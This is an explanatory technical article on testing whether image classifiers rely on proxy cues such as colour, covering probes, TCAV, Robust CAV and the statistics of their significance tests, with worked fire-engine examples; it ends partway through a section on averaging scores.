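# Testing whether an image classifier relies on colour or another proxy cue: concept-level hypothesis tests in model audits

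## What it means for a classifier to rely on colour

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "fire engine" or "bus". Developers gather photographs labelled by people, and a training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network's labels mostly match the human ones. They then test the network on held-out photographs, which were not used in training, and count how many it labels correctly.

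That count doesn't show which features of the photographs produced the answers. If most of the fire engines in the collection are red, a network that responds to ladders and equipment lockers will score well, and so will one that responds to red paint. Developers generally have an intended cue, a feature they want the classifier to use for a class. A proxy cue is a feature that accompanies the class in the data but should not decide it; many papers call it a shortcut or a spurious cue. Many documented cases come from medical imaging. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) lists chest tubes in X-rays of collapsed lungs, ink circles around suspicious skin lesions, and the rulers that clinicians use to measure lesions. These appear in the image because a clinician has already suspected or treated the disease, so they predict the diagnosis well but would be useless for a patient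 nobody has examined yet.

An auditor can check for a proxy cue by choosing a concept, which here means a property people can name and label in an image, such as "red", "striped" or "has a ruler". The auditor then uses held-out images labelled for that concept (the audit set) to test whether the classifier's predictions depend on the concept.

### Correlated, encoded, relied on

People who ask whether a model "uses red" may mean any of three things.

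An auditor can check whether red is correlated with the class in the photographs before any model exists. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for auditing text classifiers, defines a spurious correlation as a label y and an attribute a for which P(y | a) differs from P(y) in the training data. Taken literally, this definition covers ladders as well as red paint, so it only identifies candidates, and someone must still judge which of them are proxies.

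A network encodes red if someone could recover the colour from its internal activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to a label, whether or not the network uses the colour to predict that label. The usual test is a linear probe, a simple linear classifier trained to predict the concept from one layer's activations.

Does the prediction rely on red? It does if the prediction would change when the colour changed and everything else stayed the same.

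An audit tests whether a classifier relies on colour, which can't be established just by showing that colour correlates with the labels or that the network encodes it. A trained model may rely on only some of the attributes that correlate with its labels, as *UNMASK* notes. Similarly, *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, points out that being able to decode the scanner or the hospital from a network does not demonstrate that the network's diagnosis depends on it. The term "spurious" can confuse matters because papers define it differently. *UNMASK* treats spuriousness as a property of the data. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of dog breeds on misleading backgrounds, treats it as a property of the model, calling a correlated feature "spurious" only if the classifier treats it as a feature of the class.

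### Whether red is a proxy depends on the city

Fire engines vary in colour. Firehouse's *Does Vehicle Color Play a Role in Fire Apparatus Safety?* describes a 1984 comparison of accident rates across nine fire departments, five of which ran red vehicles and four lime-yellow. A classifier that relies on red to recognise fire engines might do tolerably in the five cities with red ones, but it would miss the lime-yellow ones in the other four.

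The same reliance on colour can be harmless in one place and a serious fault in another, and an auditor cannot tell which from the training photographs. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers to see what researchers mean when they call a correlation spurious. Only 12 papers relied on a causal definition, which is the standard one in statistics. The most common reason, in 126 papers, was that the correlation fails to generalise to new data; 104 appealed to relevance to the task, 80 to harm and 53 to whether a human would use the same feature (a paper could count under more than one heading). The verdict on using red paint to recognise fire engines depends on which of these reasons is applied. A human would certainly use the paint, but the cue does not generalise to a city with lime-yellow engines. Bell and Wang also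 observe that researchers who appeal to generalisation rarely specify which new settings they have in mind, although the setting determines whether red paint is a reliable cue.

Deciding whether a concept is a proxy is even harder in medicine, because an attribute such as age or sex can be a real risk factor. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) point out in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* that breast cancer is more common in women, and that removing such information from a model may make its diagnoses worse. A test can assess whether a model relies on a concept, but people who know where the model will be used have to decide whether to call that concept a proxy.

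### Two classifiers that both score 90%

Suppose an audit set contains 1,000 photographs. Of these, 500 show fire engines, 450 of them red, and 500 show other vehicles, 50 of them red. Red is strongly correlated with the fire engine class, since P(fire engine | red) is 0.9 while P(fire engine) is 0.5.

Model A does not use colour. It is right 90% of the time in every group: red fire engines, non-red fire engines, other red vehicles and other non-red vehicles. Model B outputs "fire engine" exactly when the vehicle is red.

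| Photographs | Number | A outputs "fire engine" | B outputs "fire engine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red fire engines | 450 | 405 | 450 |
| Non-red fire engines | 50 | 45 | 0 |
| Red other vehicles | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| Non-red other vehicles | 450 | 45 | 0 |
| All red vehicles | 500 | 410 (82%) | 500 (100%) |
| All non-red vehicles | 500 | 90 (18%) | 0 (0%) |
| Correct answers | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 900 (90%) |

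Accuracy does not distinguish A from B until the vehicles change. In a city where all 500 fire engines are lime-yellow and the other traffic is the same, A still classifies 90% of vehicles correctly, but B's accuracy falls to 45%. B's correct answers there are all non-red cars and buses that it labels as not fire engines.

B is an exaggerated case, but training can push a real network towards it. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes how a network trained directly to predict labels can use the proxy to fit the majority of examples, here the 900 photographs in which colour and class agree. Once the network fits these confidently, its training error on them levels off, and it has little left to gain from learning the intended cue. It then overfits to the minority of examples for which the proxy predicts the wrong class. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut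 Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports the resulting behaviour in experiments that included small photographs with artificial textures laid over them. If a texture was highly predictive early in training, accuracy was high when texture and class matched and poor when they conflicted.

Classifier A in the table does not rely on colour, yet it outputs "fire engine" for 82% of red vehicles and 18% of non-red ones, a gap of 64 percentage points. The gap arises because 90% of the red vehicles are fire engines and A is good at recognising fire engines. A perfect classifier would have a larger gap of 80 points, because it would output "fire engine" for 90% of red vehicles and 10% of non-red ones. If an auditor treats the raw association between colour and prediction as reliance, a model that doesn't rely on colour will therefore look more suspicious as it becomes more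 accurate.

### Encoding is cheap

Probing the network's layers does not remove the difficulty, because colour is among the easiest concepts to find there. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained linear classifiers to read various concepts from the layers of an image network, and for simple concepts such as colour, accuracy was high throughout the network. If nearly every network encodes colour, finding that a particular one does is little evidence that it relies on colour.

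A probe can even succeed because of the correlation alone. Suppose a probe receives only model A's final answer and predicts "red" when that answer is "fire engine" and "not red" otherwise. It is right for 820 of the 1,000 photographs. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *ICON decomposition* that a probe's accuracy on a concept reflects the correlations in the audit set as well as the model's reliance on that concept.

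The clearest measurements come from Brown and colleagues, who trained chest X-ray classifiers to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They varied how strongly each network encoded the patient's age and whether age was correlated with the disease in the training data. They then compared networks from which a probe could recover age equally well, to within about nine years. The disparity in performance per decade of age was 1.6% for networks trained on balanced data and 47% for those trained on data with an exaggerated age difference. Disparity between age groups isn't quite the same thing as reliance on age, but measuring how well a network encodes age clearly misses this difference.

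*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* cites a similar case from pathology, in which a researcher suppressed hospital information in the features of a tissue-image model called UNI. The AUC for identifying the hospital (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for identifying disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. Identifying disease evidently didn't require most of the hospital information the network encoded. These results don't show whether the diagnosis had been using that information before the suppression.

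According to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), information may be easy to decode from a late layer yet play no part in the output, or it may affect the output before a linear probe can easily find it. So even if a probe fails to find colour, the classifier may still rely on it.

### A significant result for a model that makes no use of red

Auditors usually apply a significance test to comparisons like the 82% and 18% above. The test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim of no effect that the data might contradict. Here, the null hypothesis is that A outputs "fire engine" equally often for red and non-red vehicles. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. With 500 vehicles of each kind, chance would seldom produce a gap of more than about 6 percentage points. A's gap is 64 percentage points, so the p-value is very close to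 zero.

The auditor correctly rejects the null hypothesis, because A's output is associated with red. But the auditor would be wrong to report that A relies on red, since the null hypothesis wasn't about reliance. Collecting more photographs won't help, because it will just make the p-value even smaller.

In the textbook sense, a false positive is the rejection of a true null hypothesis. Auditors who reject whenever the p-value is below 0.05 have a 5% chance of making this error each time they test an irrelevant concept, so an audit of twenty irrelevant concepts should produce about one false positive by chance. Rane and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any concept that a method rates as important although the model's representation does not depend on it. Flagging A for red is a false positive in this broader sense, and it can happen even when every calculation is correct.

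Power is the probability that a test rejects a false null hypothesis. It grows with the size of the effect and with the number of informative images, which may be far smaller than the total. A and B differ most on the 50 non-red fire engines and the 50 red vehicles of other kinds. A test on an audit set with only five of each would have very little power to detect the difference, however many red fire engines the set contained.

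Low power makes negative results hard to interpret. Brown and colleagues looked for a correlation between how strongly networks encoded age and how unevenly the networks performed across ages. For effusion, the correlation was −0.224 (p = 0.0156), and they concluded that the networks had learned a shortcut. For a skin classifier's acne predictions, it was −0.177 (p = 0.0746), and they concluded that a shortcut did not appear to be the cause. The two correlations are nearly the same size, but their p-values fall on either side of 0.05. The acne result is better read as "no clear effect found" than as evidence that there was none.

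### Heat maps, and the evidence that can do better

A heat map, or saliency map, marks the pixels that most affected a classification. The pixels of a fire engine's side panel carry its colour, shape and lettering, so a bright patch there could reflect reliance on any of them. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) warns that such maps do not usually highlight colour directly, because it is a general property with no location of its own. In the paper's user study, general properties made up 16% of the features people mentioned when they had the maps and 45% when they did not.

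Four kinds of evidence bear on reliance more directly. Auditors can measure sensitivity inside the network by shifting its activations in the direction that represents "red" and checking whether the class score rises. Kim and colleagues used this method to find that red was important for fire engines. Auditors can also look for statistical dependence between colour and the predictions a model has already made. Some of these tests hold the true label fixed, and A's 64-point gap disappears under them. A third option is to change the vehicle's colour in the photograph and run the classifier again. Finally, auditors can try any of these tests on models in which they have planted a known cue, to find out whether the test would flag a model like B but not one like A.

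## Testing sensitivity to a concept direction inside the network

In 2017 Kim and colleagues proposed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a way to measure how a network's class scores respond to a concept. An auditor can apply it to a finished network without retraining, and the concept can be one that nobody labelled in the training data. Researchers were still publishing refinements of TCAV in 2026.

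### How TCAV works

To test whether "red" matters for the class "fire engine", an auditor works through five steps:

1. Collect images that show the concept, and a comparison set of random images. Kim and colleagues sometimes used as few as 30 concept images, which they found with an image search engine.
2. Choose a layer of the network, run both sets of images through it and record the activations. If the layer has m neurons, each image becomes a list of m numbers, or a point in m-dimensional space.
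3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the concept points from the random ones. Its boundary is flat, like a sheet of card dividing a box. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the arrow of length 1 that stands at right angles to this boundary and points to the concept side.
4. Run photographs of fire engines through the network. For each one, compute the gradient of the fire engine score with respect to the layer's activations, and take the dot product of the gradient and the CAV. The result, S, is that photograph's sensitivity to the concept.
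5. Report the share of the photographs for which S is above zero. This share is the TCAV score.

The class score in step 4 is the logit, the number a network computes for each class before it converts them all into probabilities. The gradient lists how fast the logit would rise for a small increase in each activation. If a stands for an image's activations, h(a) for the class score and v for the CAV, then

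S = limit, as ε goes to 0, of [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v

S is the slope of the class score in the direction of the CAV. It is positive if the angle between the gradient and the CAV is less than 90 degrees and negative if the angle is greater, as Li explains in the textbook chapter *Detecting Concepts*.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons and the CAV for red is (0.6, 0.8). Three photographs of fire engines might give these results:

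| Photograph | Gradient | Dot product with the CAV | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) | 0.4 |
| 2 | (1, −2) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−2) | −1.0 |
| 3 | (3, 1) | 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 | 2.6 |

Two of the three sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 2/3. It would still be 2/3 if the third sensitivity were 0.001, or if the second were −100, because the score depends only on how many sensitivities are positive. The *TCAV Image* tutorial for the Captum software library reports a magnitude alongside the score. In its example, two CAVs for stripes, fitted against different random images, both gave a score of 1.0 for zebras at one layer, but the magnitudes were 2.20 and 1.08.

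Counting signs also makes the score unstable. If photograph 1 had a sensitivity of 0.01 and a slightly different CAV changed it to −0.01, the TCAV score would fall from 2/3 to 1/3. To avoid this, *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces each photograph's 0 or 1 with Φ(αS), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α sets how steeply the value rises from 0 to 1. A sensitivity near zero then contributes about 0.5. With α = 1, the three photographs in the table contribute 0.66, 0.16 and 1.00, which average 0.60.

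The TCAV score also depends on the choice of layer. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) prove in *E-TCAV* that if everything after a layer is linear, the score at that layer can only be 0 or 1. In several common families of image network, everything after the last pooling layer is usually linear. A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so S is the same for every photograph, and either all of them count towards the score or none do. A score of 1 for red at such a layer doesn't show how strongly the network responds to red, since S could be tiny.

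### The original significance test

Any two sets of images will yield a CAV, even if both are random, so Kim and colleagues added a significance test. The auditor keeps the same concept images and refits the CAV many times, typically 500, using a new batch of random images each time. Each refit gives a TCAV score, and the auditor runs a two-sided t-test on these scores, with the null hypothesis that the TCAV score is 0.5.

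A score of 0.5 means that moving towards the concept raises the class score on half of the photographs. The test is two-sided, so a score well below 0.5 can also be significant, and would mean that moving towards the concept tends to lower the class score. To guard against chance findings, Kim and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of hypotheses, m. They set m = 2, so an auditor working at the 0.05 level needs a p-value below 0.025.

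In the original experiments, the test removed a misleading result for zebras, a high score for the concept "dotted" at one layer. Later users have changed the procedure. Li recommends at least 10 random sets, sets m to the number of concepts under test, and compares the concept's scores with those of CAVs fitted to random images instead of with 0.5. Captum also compares the concept with random sets. The random images matter because scores can be unstable from one batch to the next, particularly for concepts with little effect.

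### Red against the other colours

CAVs for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often point in similar directions. If an auditor fits a CAV for red against random photographs, it may partly represent bright colour in general. Kim and colleagues therefore introduced relative CAVs, which replace the random images with examples of related concepts. For red, the auditor fits the CAV to separate red images from green, blue and yellow ones.

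*Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021) reports that the colour examples in the TCAV experiments were patches of colour with random noise added. A classifier trained to separate red patches from ordinary photographs could succeed just by detecting that they are patches. Using patches on both sides of the comparison prevents this.

The score is also relative to what the concept is compared with. Suppose an auditor compares red with green alone. Swapping the two reverses the CAV, so the vector (0.6, 0.8) becomes (−0.6, −0.8), the sensitivities in the table become −0.4, 1.0 and −2.6, and the score becomes 1/3. Unless some sensitivity is exactly zero, the scores for red and green add up to 1, so one of them will be at least 0.5 even if the network uses neither colour.

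Kim and colleagues applied relative CAVs to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two then widely used image networks. Besides the result for red and fire engines, they found that stripes were important for recognising zebras, and Siberian huskies for recognising dogsleds. They described these results as confirming common sense, but that is a weak check, and nobody had independent evidence of what these networks relied on. People expect red to matter because most fire engines are red, and they would expect this even if the network used only ladders.

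Kim and colleagues tested a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, it had a relatively high TCAV score for a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. The researchers considered this consistent with the network's tendency to mark grade 1 eyes as grade 2. The fit isn't very good, because if these aneurysms raise the grade 1 score, one would expect the network to mark grade 2 eyes as grade 1 instead.

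### Why an accurate colour vector is weak evidence

Fitting a CAV also gives an accuracy, the share of held-out images that the linear classifier classifies correctly. Schnoor and colleagues treat this accuracy as evidence that the network encodes the concept, and the sensitivities as evidence that it uses the concept.

The high accuracy for colour at every layer is very little evidence that the network relies on colour, because colour can be just as easy to read from an untrained network. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated images of shapes in various colours and textures. A linear classifier could read colour perfectly from an untrained ResNet-50 and from the final convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. When they trained networks to classify shape or texture, with colour irrelevant to the task, colour became harder to read, but accuracy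 stayed above chance.

High accuracy would be stronger evidence that the network uses a concept if the concept is difficult to extract. In a further experiment without images, Hermann and Lampinen gave small networks an easy feature and a hard one, and measured reliance directly by making one feature at a time useless. They could read the easy feature from the network whether or not it predicted the label, but could reliably read the hard one only when the network was using it.

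Their results give a reason to suspect colour before testing a network. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, the trained networks represented colour much better than shape. In the experiment without images, the networks relied more on an easy feature that matched the label 80% of the time than on a hard one that matched it 90% of the time. If red is easy to extract and most fire engines are red, a network may well come to rely on it.

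The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that some of what a probe can read from a layer may be left over from earlier processing and never used again. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports an example in networks that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could accurately read the count from the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects, but those parts had no causal influence on the answer. In the middle layers, the parts corresponding to the objects did influence the answer, although a probe could read the count from them only weakly.

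Even an accurate colour probe may not depend on the colour in the picture. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, trained probes to predict an object's usual colour, such as yellow for a banana. On the largest network they tested, accuracy was 80.6% for colour images and 48.0% after they converted the images to greyscale and evened out the brightness. Always choosing the most common colour would give about 14%. The greyscale probes' predictions often followed the object's identity.

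### What a high score for red establishes

Suppose an audit finds a significant TCAV score of 0.9 for red, measured on fire engines at one layer. This means that for about 90% of the fire engine photographs, a very small shift of that layer's activations along the fitted direction raises the class score. Because this result describes the network's own computation, it is better evidence than the raw association between colour and output.

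To conclude that the network relies on red, the auditor has to assume that the direction represents red and not something that accompanies it. High CAV accuracy is weak evidence for this assumption. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes without any examples of the target concept, and these probes still reached 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes. The auditor also has to assume that the effect is large enough to matter, because the slope can be positive on every photograph even when no realistic change of colour would change any label.

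The score can also miss reliance on colour. Model B from the earlier example outputs "fire engine" exactly when the vehicle is red. Suppose its class score climbs steeply as a vehicle goes from orange to red and then levels off. A plainly red fire engine sits on the level part, so making it slightly redder doesn't change the class score, and S is about zero. TCAV could then return an unremarkable score for a model that uses only colour. It could also return 0.5 if red strongly raised the class score on half the photographs and strongly lowered it on the other half. Colour would then affect every prediction, even though Schnoor and colleagues describe scores near 0.5 as neutral.

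TCAV scores also do not measure the false alarms that a proxy cue can cause, such as a red van labelled "fire engine", because the auditor computes the score for "fire engine" on pictures of fire engines. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability of sufficiency, which does cover such cases. Here, it would be the probability that a non-red vehicle the network does not label "fire engine" would get that label if it were made red. Estimating it requires a way to generate the changed image and a causal model of how the concepts affect one another. TCAV needs neither, which makes it much easier to run but limits what it can show.

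### A test with captions

Kim and colleagues ran one experiment with separate evidence of what the networks used. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption in each picture. With no noise, the caption always named the right class. At a noise level of 30%, each caption had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random word. They trained four networks, each at a different noise level, so a network could learn from the picture, the caption or both.

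To find out whether each network had learned from the picture or the caption, the researchers tested it on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, they concluded that the network had been using the picture. For each class, they then fitted one CAV for the picture and another for the caption, using captions surrounded by shuffled pixels, and compared the TCAV scores with the accuracy on pictures without captions.

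TCAV scores agreed well with accuracy on images without captions. For cabs, this accuracy was high at every noise level, and the picture concept had a higher TCAV score than the caption concept. For cucumbers, the networks sometimes used the caption and sometimes the picture. As the captions became noisier, both the accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the picture rose. The cab network relied more on the picture even when the caption perfectly predicted the label, so inferring which cue a network uses from its training data alone is risky.

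The experiment supports TCAV, but only in a few small cases, and Kim and colleagues call the ground truth approximate. Removing the captions shows whether the picture is enough for a correct answer, but not whether the network ignores captions when they are present. A network might recognise an uncaptioned cab and still change its answer when the caption reads "cucumber". A block of text at the bottom of a picture is also easier to isolate than red paint, which covers the object the network is supposed to recognise.

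Kim and colleagues also used the same networks to compare their method with heat maps. They recruited 50 people online and showed them pictures with heat maps made by two methods, for the networks trained at 0% and 100% noise. Participants rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference between the two or picked the wrong one.

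This is good evidence that people can't reliably read such a fact off a heat map. It's weaker evidence that TCAV explains networks better to people, because the study compared TCAV scores with people's interpretations of heat maps and never showed participants the scores.

### Robust CAV: a longer step and a stricter test

In 2021 Pfau and colleagues introduced Robust CAV, which changes both TCAV's sensitivity measure and its significance test. TCAV uses the slope at a single point, which can mislead if the class score changes nonlinearly along the CAV. Suppose that moving activations a distance t along the CAV changes the class score by t − t²/5. The slope at the start is 1, so TCAV counts the image as positively sensitive to the concept. But at a distance of 10, the score is 10 lower than at the start.

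Robust CAV takes the step and measures what happens. If p(a) is the probability the network assigns to the class when the layer's activations are a, the sensitivity of one image is

s = p(a + αv) − p(a)

where v again has length 1 and α is now the length of the step, which Pfau and colleagues set to 10. For a whole class, they take the share of images with s at or above zero and subtract 0.5, so that 0 stands for an irrelevant concept. The class-level score therefore still discards magnitude, although the individual values of s retain it.

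They test significance with a permutation test. The auditor shuffles the concept labels among the example images, so that the label "red" no longer tracks colour, and fits a CAV to the shuffled labels. Repeating this 500 times, as they do, gives the range of scores that meaningless CAVs produce on this network. The p-value is the share of shuffled CAVs whose scores are at least as far from zero as the real CAV's score. They then apply a Bonferroni correction.

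Pfau and colleagues tried TCAV and Robust CAV on GoogLeNet with pairs of concept and class that looked unrelated. For colour and aprons, TCAV reported a significant effect in 100% of tests, with or without correction for multiple testing. Robust CAV reported one in 5% of tests before correction, the rate expected by chance at the 0.05 level, and in none after correction. For textures and great white sharks, TCAV again reported a significant effect in 100% of tests, while Robust CAV did so in 13% before correction and in none after.

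Most of the improvement came from the new permutation test. Pfau and colleagues combined each sensitivity measure with each test, again using textures and sharks and without correction. With the t-test, the rate of positive results was 100% for TCAV's original measure and 93% for the finite step. With the permutation test, the rates were 60% and 13%.

The researchers count all these results as false positives, but they acknowledge that they don't know whether GoogLeNet uses colour to recognise aprons. They chose the pair because a connection seemed unlikely. If the network does use colour there, some of TCAV's positive results were right and Robust CAV missed them. A method that never gave a positive result would also have had a false positive rate of 0%. The experiment does show that TCAV's original test gave a positive result every time, and a test that always does so can't help an auditor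 decide whether a network relies on red.

Pfau and colleagues used a firmer standard in an experiment on image contrast. They raised the contrast of cancerous tissue in microscope slides of lymph nodes and trained a network on the altered images, so that contrast became a clue to cancer. They then changed the contrast of test images by 3% and recorded how much each prediction moved. Given two images, Robust CAV was right 92% of the time about which prediction moved more. TCAV was right 45% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

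That comparison somewhat overstates Robust CAV's advantage. The figures come from an early layer, and at three later layers TCAV ordered 68% to 70% of the pairs correctly, compared with 83% to 91% for Robust CAV. Kim and colleagues had also designed TCAV to describe whole classes, not to rank individual images. Robust CAV still did better at every layer, and step length had little effect on its results. It ordered between 81% and 94% of pairs correctly with steps from 0.1 to 100.

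Robust CAV did much less well on textured clothing, where it ordered 64% of pairs correctly and TCAV 53%. Pfau and colleagues traced this to the CAV itself. A CAV is a single direction, so it works best if changing the concept shifts every image's activations in roughly the same way. They measured these shifts by comparing each image's activations before and after an edit. By their measure, the best single direction captured 37% to 84% of the shifts for contrast, depending on the layer, but only 24% to 44% for clothing textures. Taking a longer step along the CAV does not solve this. A negative result from Robust CAV may therefore mean that the network ignores the concept or that no single direction represents it at that layer.

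## How random examples and repeated runs affect the significance test

In the t-test that Kim and colleagues proposed, the sample size is the number of times the auditor refits the CAV with new random images, which can be as large as the computer allows. If s is the number of refits,

t = (mean score − 0.5) / (standard deviation of the scores / √s)

Suppose the scores for red have a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.10:

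| Refits | t | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.05 |
| 500 | 4.5 | 0.00001 |

The network is the same in every row, but an auditor would report no significant effect of red after 10 refits and a highly significant effect after the usual 500. With 500 refits, even a mean score of 0.511 would be statistically significant.

The null hypothesis is that the mean score over all possible batches of random images is exactly 0.5. There is no reason to expect exactly 0.5 for any particular concept, so with enough refits nearly every concept becomes significant. This probably helps explain why Pfau and colleagues got a positive result every time they applied the test to colour and aprons. The mean score is more informative than the p-value, and a mean of 0.52 is close to no consistent effect.

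### What the refits have in common

Every refit uses the same concept images and the same photographs of the class, so the spread of the scores shows only how much the result depends on the random images. Running more refits would not show how much the result would change with a different set of red images or different fire engines.

Suppose that changing the set of red images would typically shift the mean score by 0.08. The standard error, allowing for both sources of noise, is then

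√(0.08² + 0.10²/500) ≈ 0.08

The t-test uses only the second term, which gives a standard error of 0.0045. Including both terms raises the standard error to about 0.08, so a mean of 0.52 is only a quarter of a standard error from 0.5. More refits would not bring the standard error below 0.08.

Sampling the class photographs also adds noise. With 50 photographs of fire engines and a score near 0.5, the standard error from this sampling is about 0.07, even if the CAV is perfectly stable.

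### Why a score can jump from 1 to 0

As Aslam and colleagues proved, the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1 at a layer where the class score is a linear function of the activations. Such a class score has the form

h(a) = w · a + b

where w is a fixed list of weights and b is a constant. The gradient is w for every photograph, so they all share the sensitivity S = w · v, and the TCAV score depends only on its sign.

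If a layer has two neurons, with weights w = (3, −2) and CAV v = (0.6, 0.8), then S = 1.8 − 1.6 = 0.2 and the TCAV score is 1. If a different batch of random images turns the CAV by about 7 degrees, to (0.50, 0.87), S becomes 1.5 − 1.74 = −0.24 and the score drops to 0. Nearly all of that drop comes from counting only the sign of S, since S itself barely changed.

At such a layer, a mean score of 0.9 over many refits means that 90% of the batches of random images gave a CAV with a positive slope, not that the slope was positive for 90% of the fire engines. If every refit gives a score of 1, the standard deviation is zero and the t statistic is undefined.

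The null value of 0.5 is a reasonable average for meaningless directions, even though no single refit can produce it. Reversing a CAV turns a score of 1 into a score of 0, so directions picked at random should give each score half the time. However, the refits in the t-test all use the same concept images, so their directions are not each picked at random. This can make the refits agree with one another even when the concept is meaningless.

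Suppose an auditor calls 30 arbitrary photographs a concept and refits the CAV against 500 batches of 30 photographs from the same source. Suppose too that the CAV is the average activation of the "concept" images minus that of the batch. Each photograph has a class score, and the TCAV score is 1 if the arbitrary set has a higher average class score than the batch and 0 otherwise. The mean TCAV score is then the share of batches with a lower average class score than the arbitrary set. Because the auditor drew the set and the batches in the same way, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With 500 refits, the t-test reports a significant effect unless the mean is within about 0.05 of 0.5, so it would flag this meaningless concept about 90% of the time.

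Comparing the real concept with many arbitrary ones, each with its own 30 photographs, solves this problem. In this example, the arbitrary concepts' mean scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so red would need a mean above 0.975 or below 0.025 to be significant at the 0.05 level. Li's procedure and Pfau and colleagues' permutation test both compare the concept with meaningless CAVs in roughly this way. Adding refits can't increase the significance without limit, because the spread of the arbitrary concepts' mean scores doesn't shrink with more refits.

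### More random images make a steadier vector

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, gave the first theoretical analysis of how the number of random images in each refit affects the variability of a CAV. They measure this variability by summing the variances of the CAV's components across repeated draws of random images, and they prove that the total falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. Using ten times as many images should therefore cut the variance to a tenth.

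Their main theorem concerns CAVs from logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear classifier. It states that

√N (β_N − β_∞) → a normal distribution with mean zero

where β_N is the CAV fitted with N random images and β_∞ is the vector it approaches as N grows. The theorem holds the concept images fixed, which matches common practice, since labelled concept images are scarce and random ones are nearly free. Wenkmann and Garreau assume that the CAV approaches a limit and do not prove it, although they check their assumptions on data.

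For image networks, they tested the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted". They varied N from 10 to 300, fitted 50 CAVs at each value, and repeated the whole procedure ten times. They then fitted a curve of the form a/N + b to the variability. The theory predicts that b is zero. At one layer of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, their fitted curves give these values:

| How the CAV was fitted | Variability at N = 10 | Variability at N = 300 |
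|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Hinge loss | 0.79 | 0.50 |

If variability fell exactly as 1/N, where N is the number of random images, it would drop by a factor of 30. It drops by a factor of about 21 with difference of means, which subtracts the average activation of the random images from that of the concept images, and about 7 with logistic regression. With hinge loss, another way to train a linear classifier, the factor is only 1.6, and Wenkmann and Garreau describe hinge loss as the default in the original TCAV software. They conclude that variability falls roughly as 1/N for all the methods, and they found the same broad trend in models for text, tables, and images paired with text. The hinge loss figures fit that conclusion poorly. An auditor who uses the default can't assume that 300 random images are enough to make the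 direction of the CAV stable.

### The score can stay noisy anyway

A steadier CAV gives steadier sensitivities, because S is the dot product of the CAV with a fixed gradient. In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, however, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as N grew, or fell at first and then levelled off. On the same ResNet-50 layer, with logistic regression, the fitted standard deviation of the score fell from 0.07 at N = 10 to 0.04 at N = 300 and would hardly fall further. In a small network that predicts income, one of the curves for the concept "male" levelled off at a standard deviation of about 0.31. With that much noise, two runs on the same network could easily give scores of 0.3 and 0.8.

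They attribute this to borderline images, whose sensitivity is at or near zero and easily changes sign. The images also share one CAV, so many of their sensitivities can change sign together. In the linear layer, the extreme case, all of them change sign together.

In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor and colleagues model the sensitivity of one image as a normal variable with mean μ and variance σ²/N, where N is the number of images. If μ is exactly zero, the sign is equally likely to be positive or negative however large N becomes, and the variance of the image's contribution stays at 1/4. If μ is small but not zero, the sign eventually settles, but with μ at 2% of σ, it takes about 9,600 images to get the sign right 97.5% of the time. A variance curve that looks flat between 10 and 300 images may therefore still be falling too slowly to notice. In their experiments on photographs of birds, the variance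 of the ordinary TCAV score fell as the number of images rose from 40 to 400.

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using difference of means and as many random images as possible to get a stable CAV, for example to remove a bias from a network. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the random images among several runs and averaging the scores. The variance of the average falls as 1/s, where s is the number of runs, which they confirmed by dividing 2,000 random images among different numbers of runs. They also warn that the right numbers depend on the network, the layer and the software, so an auditor should work them out again for each new model.

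### Averaging also changes what the score measures

Splitting a fixed supply of images among more runs leaves fewer images for each CAV. This makes each CAV noisier, so more of the directional derivatives have the wrong sign. Wrong signs pull the average TCAV score towards 0.5, as Schnoor and colleagues show.

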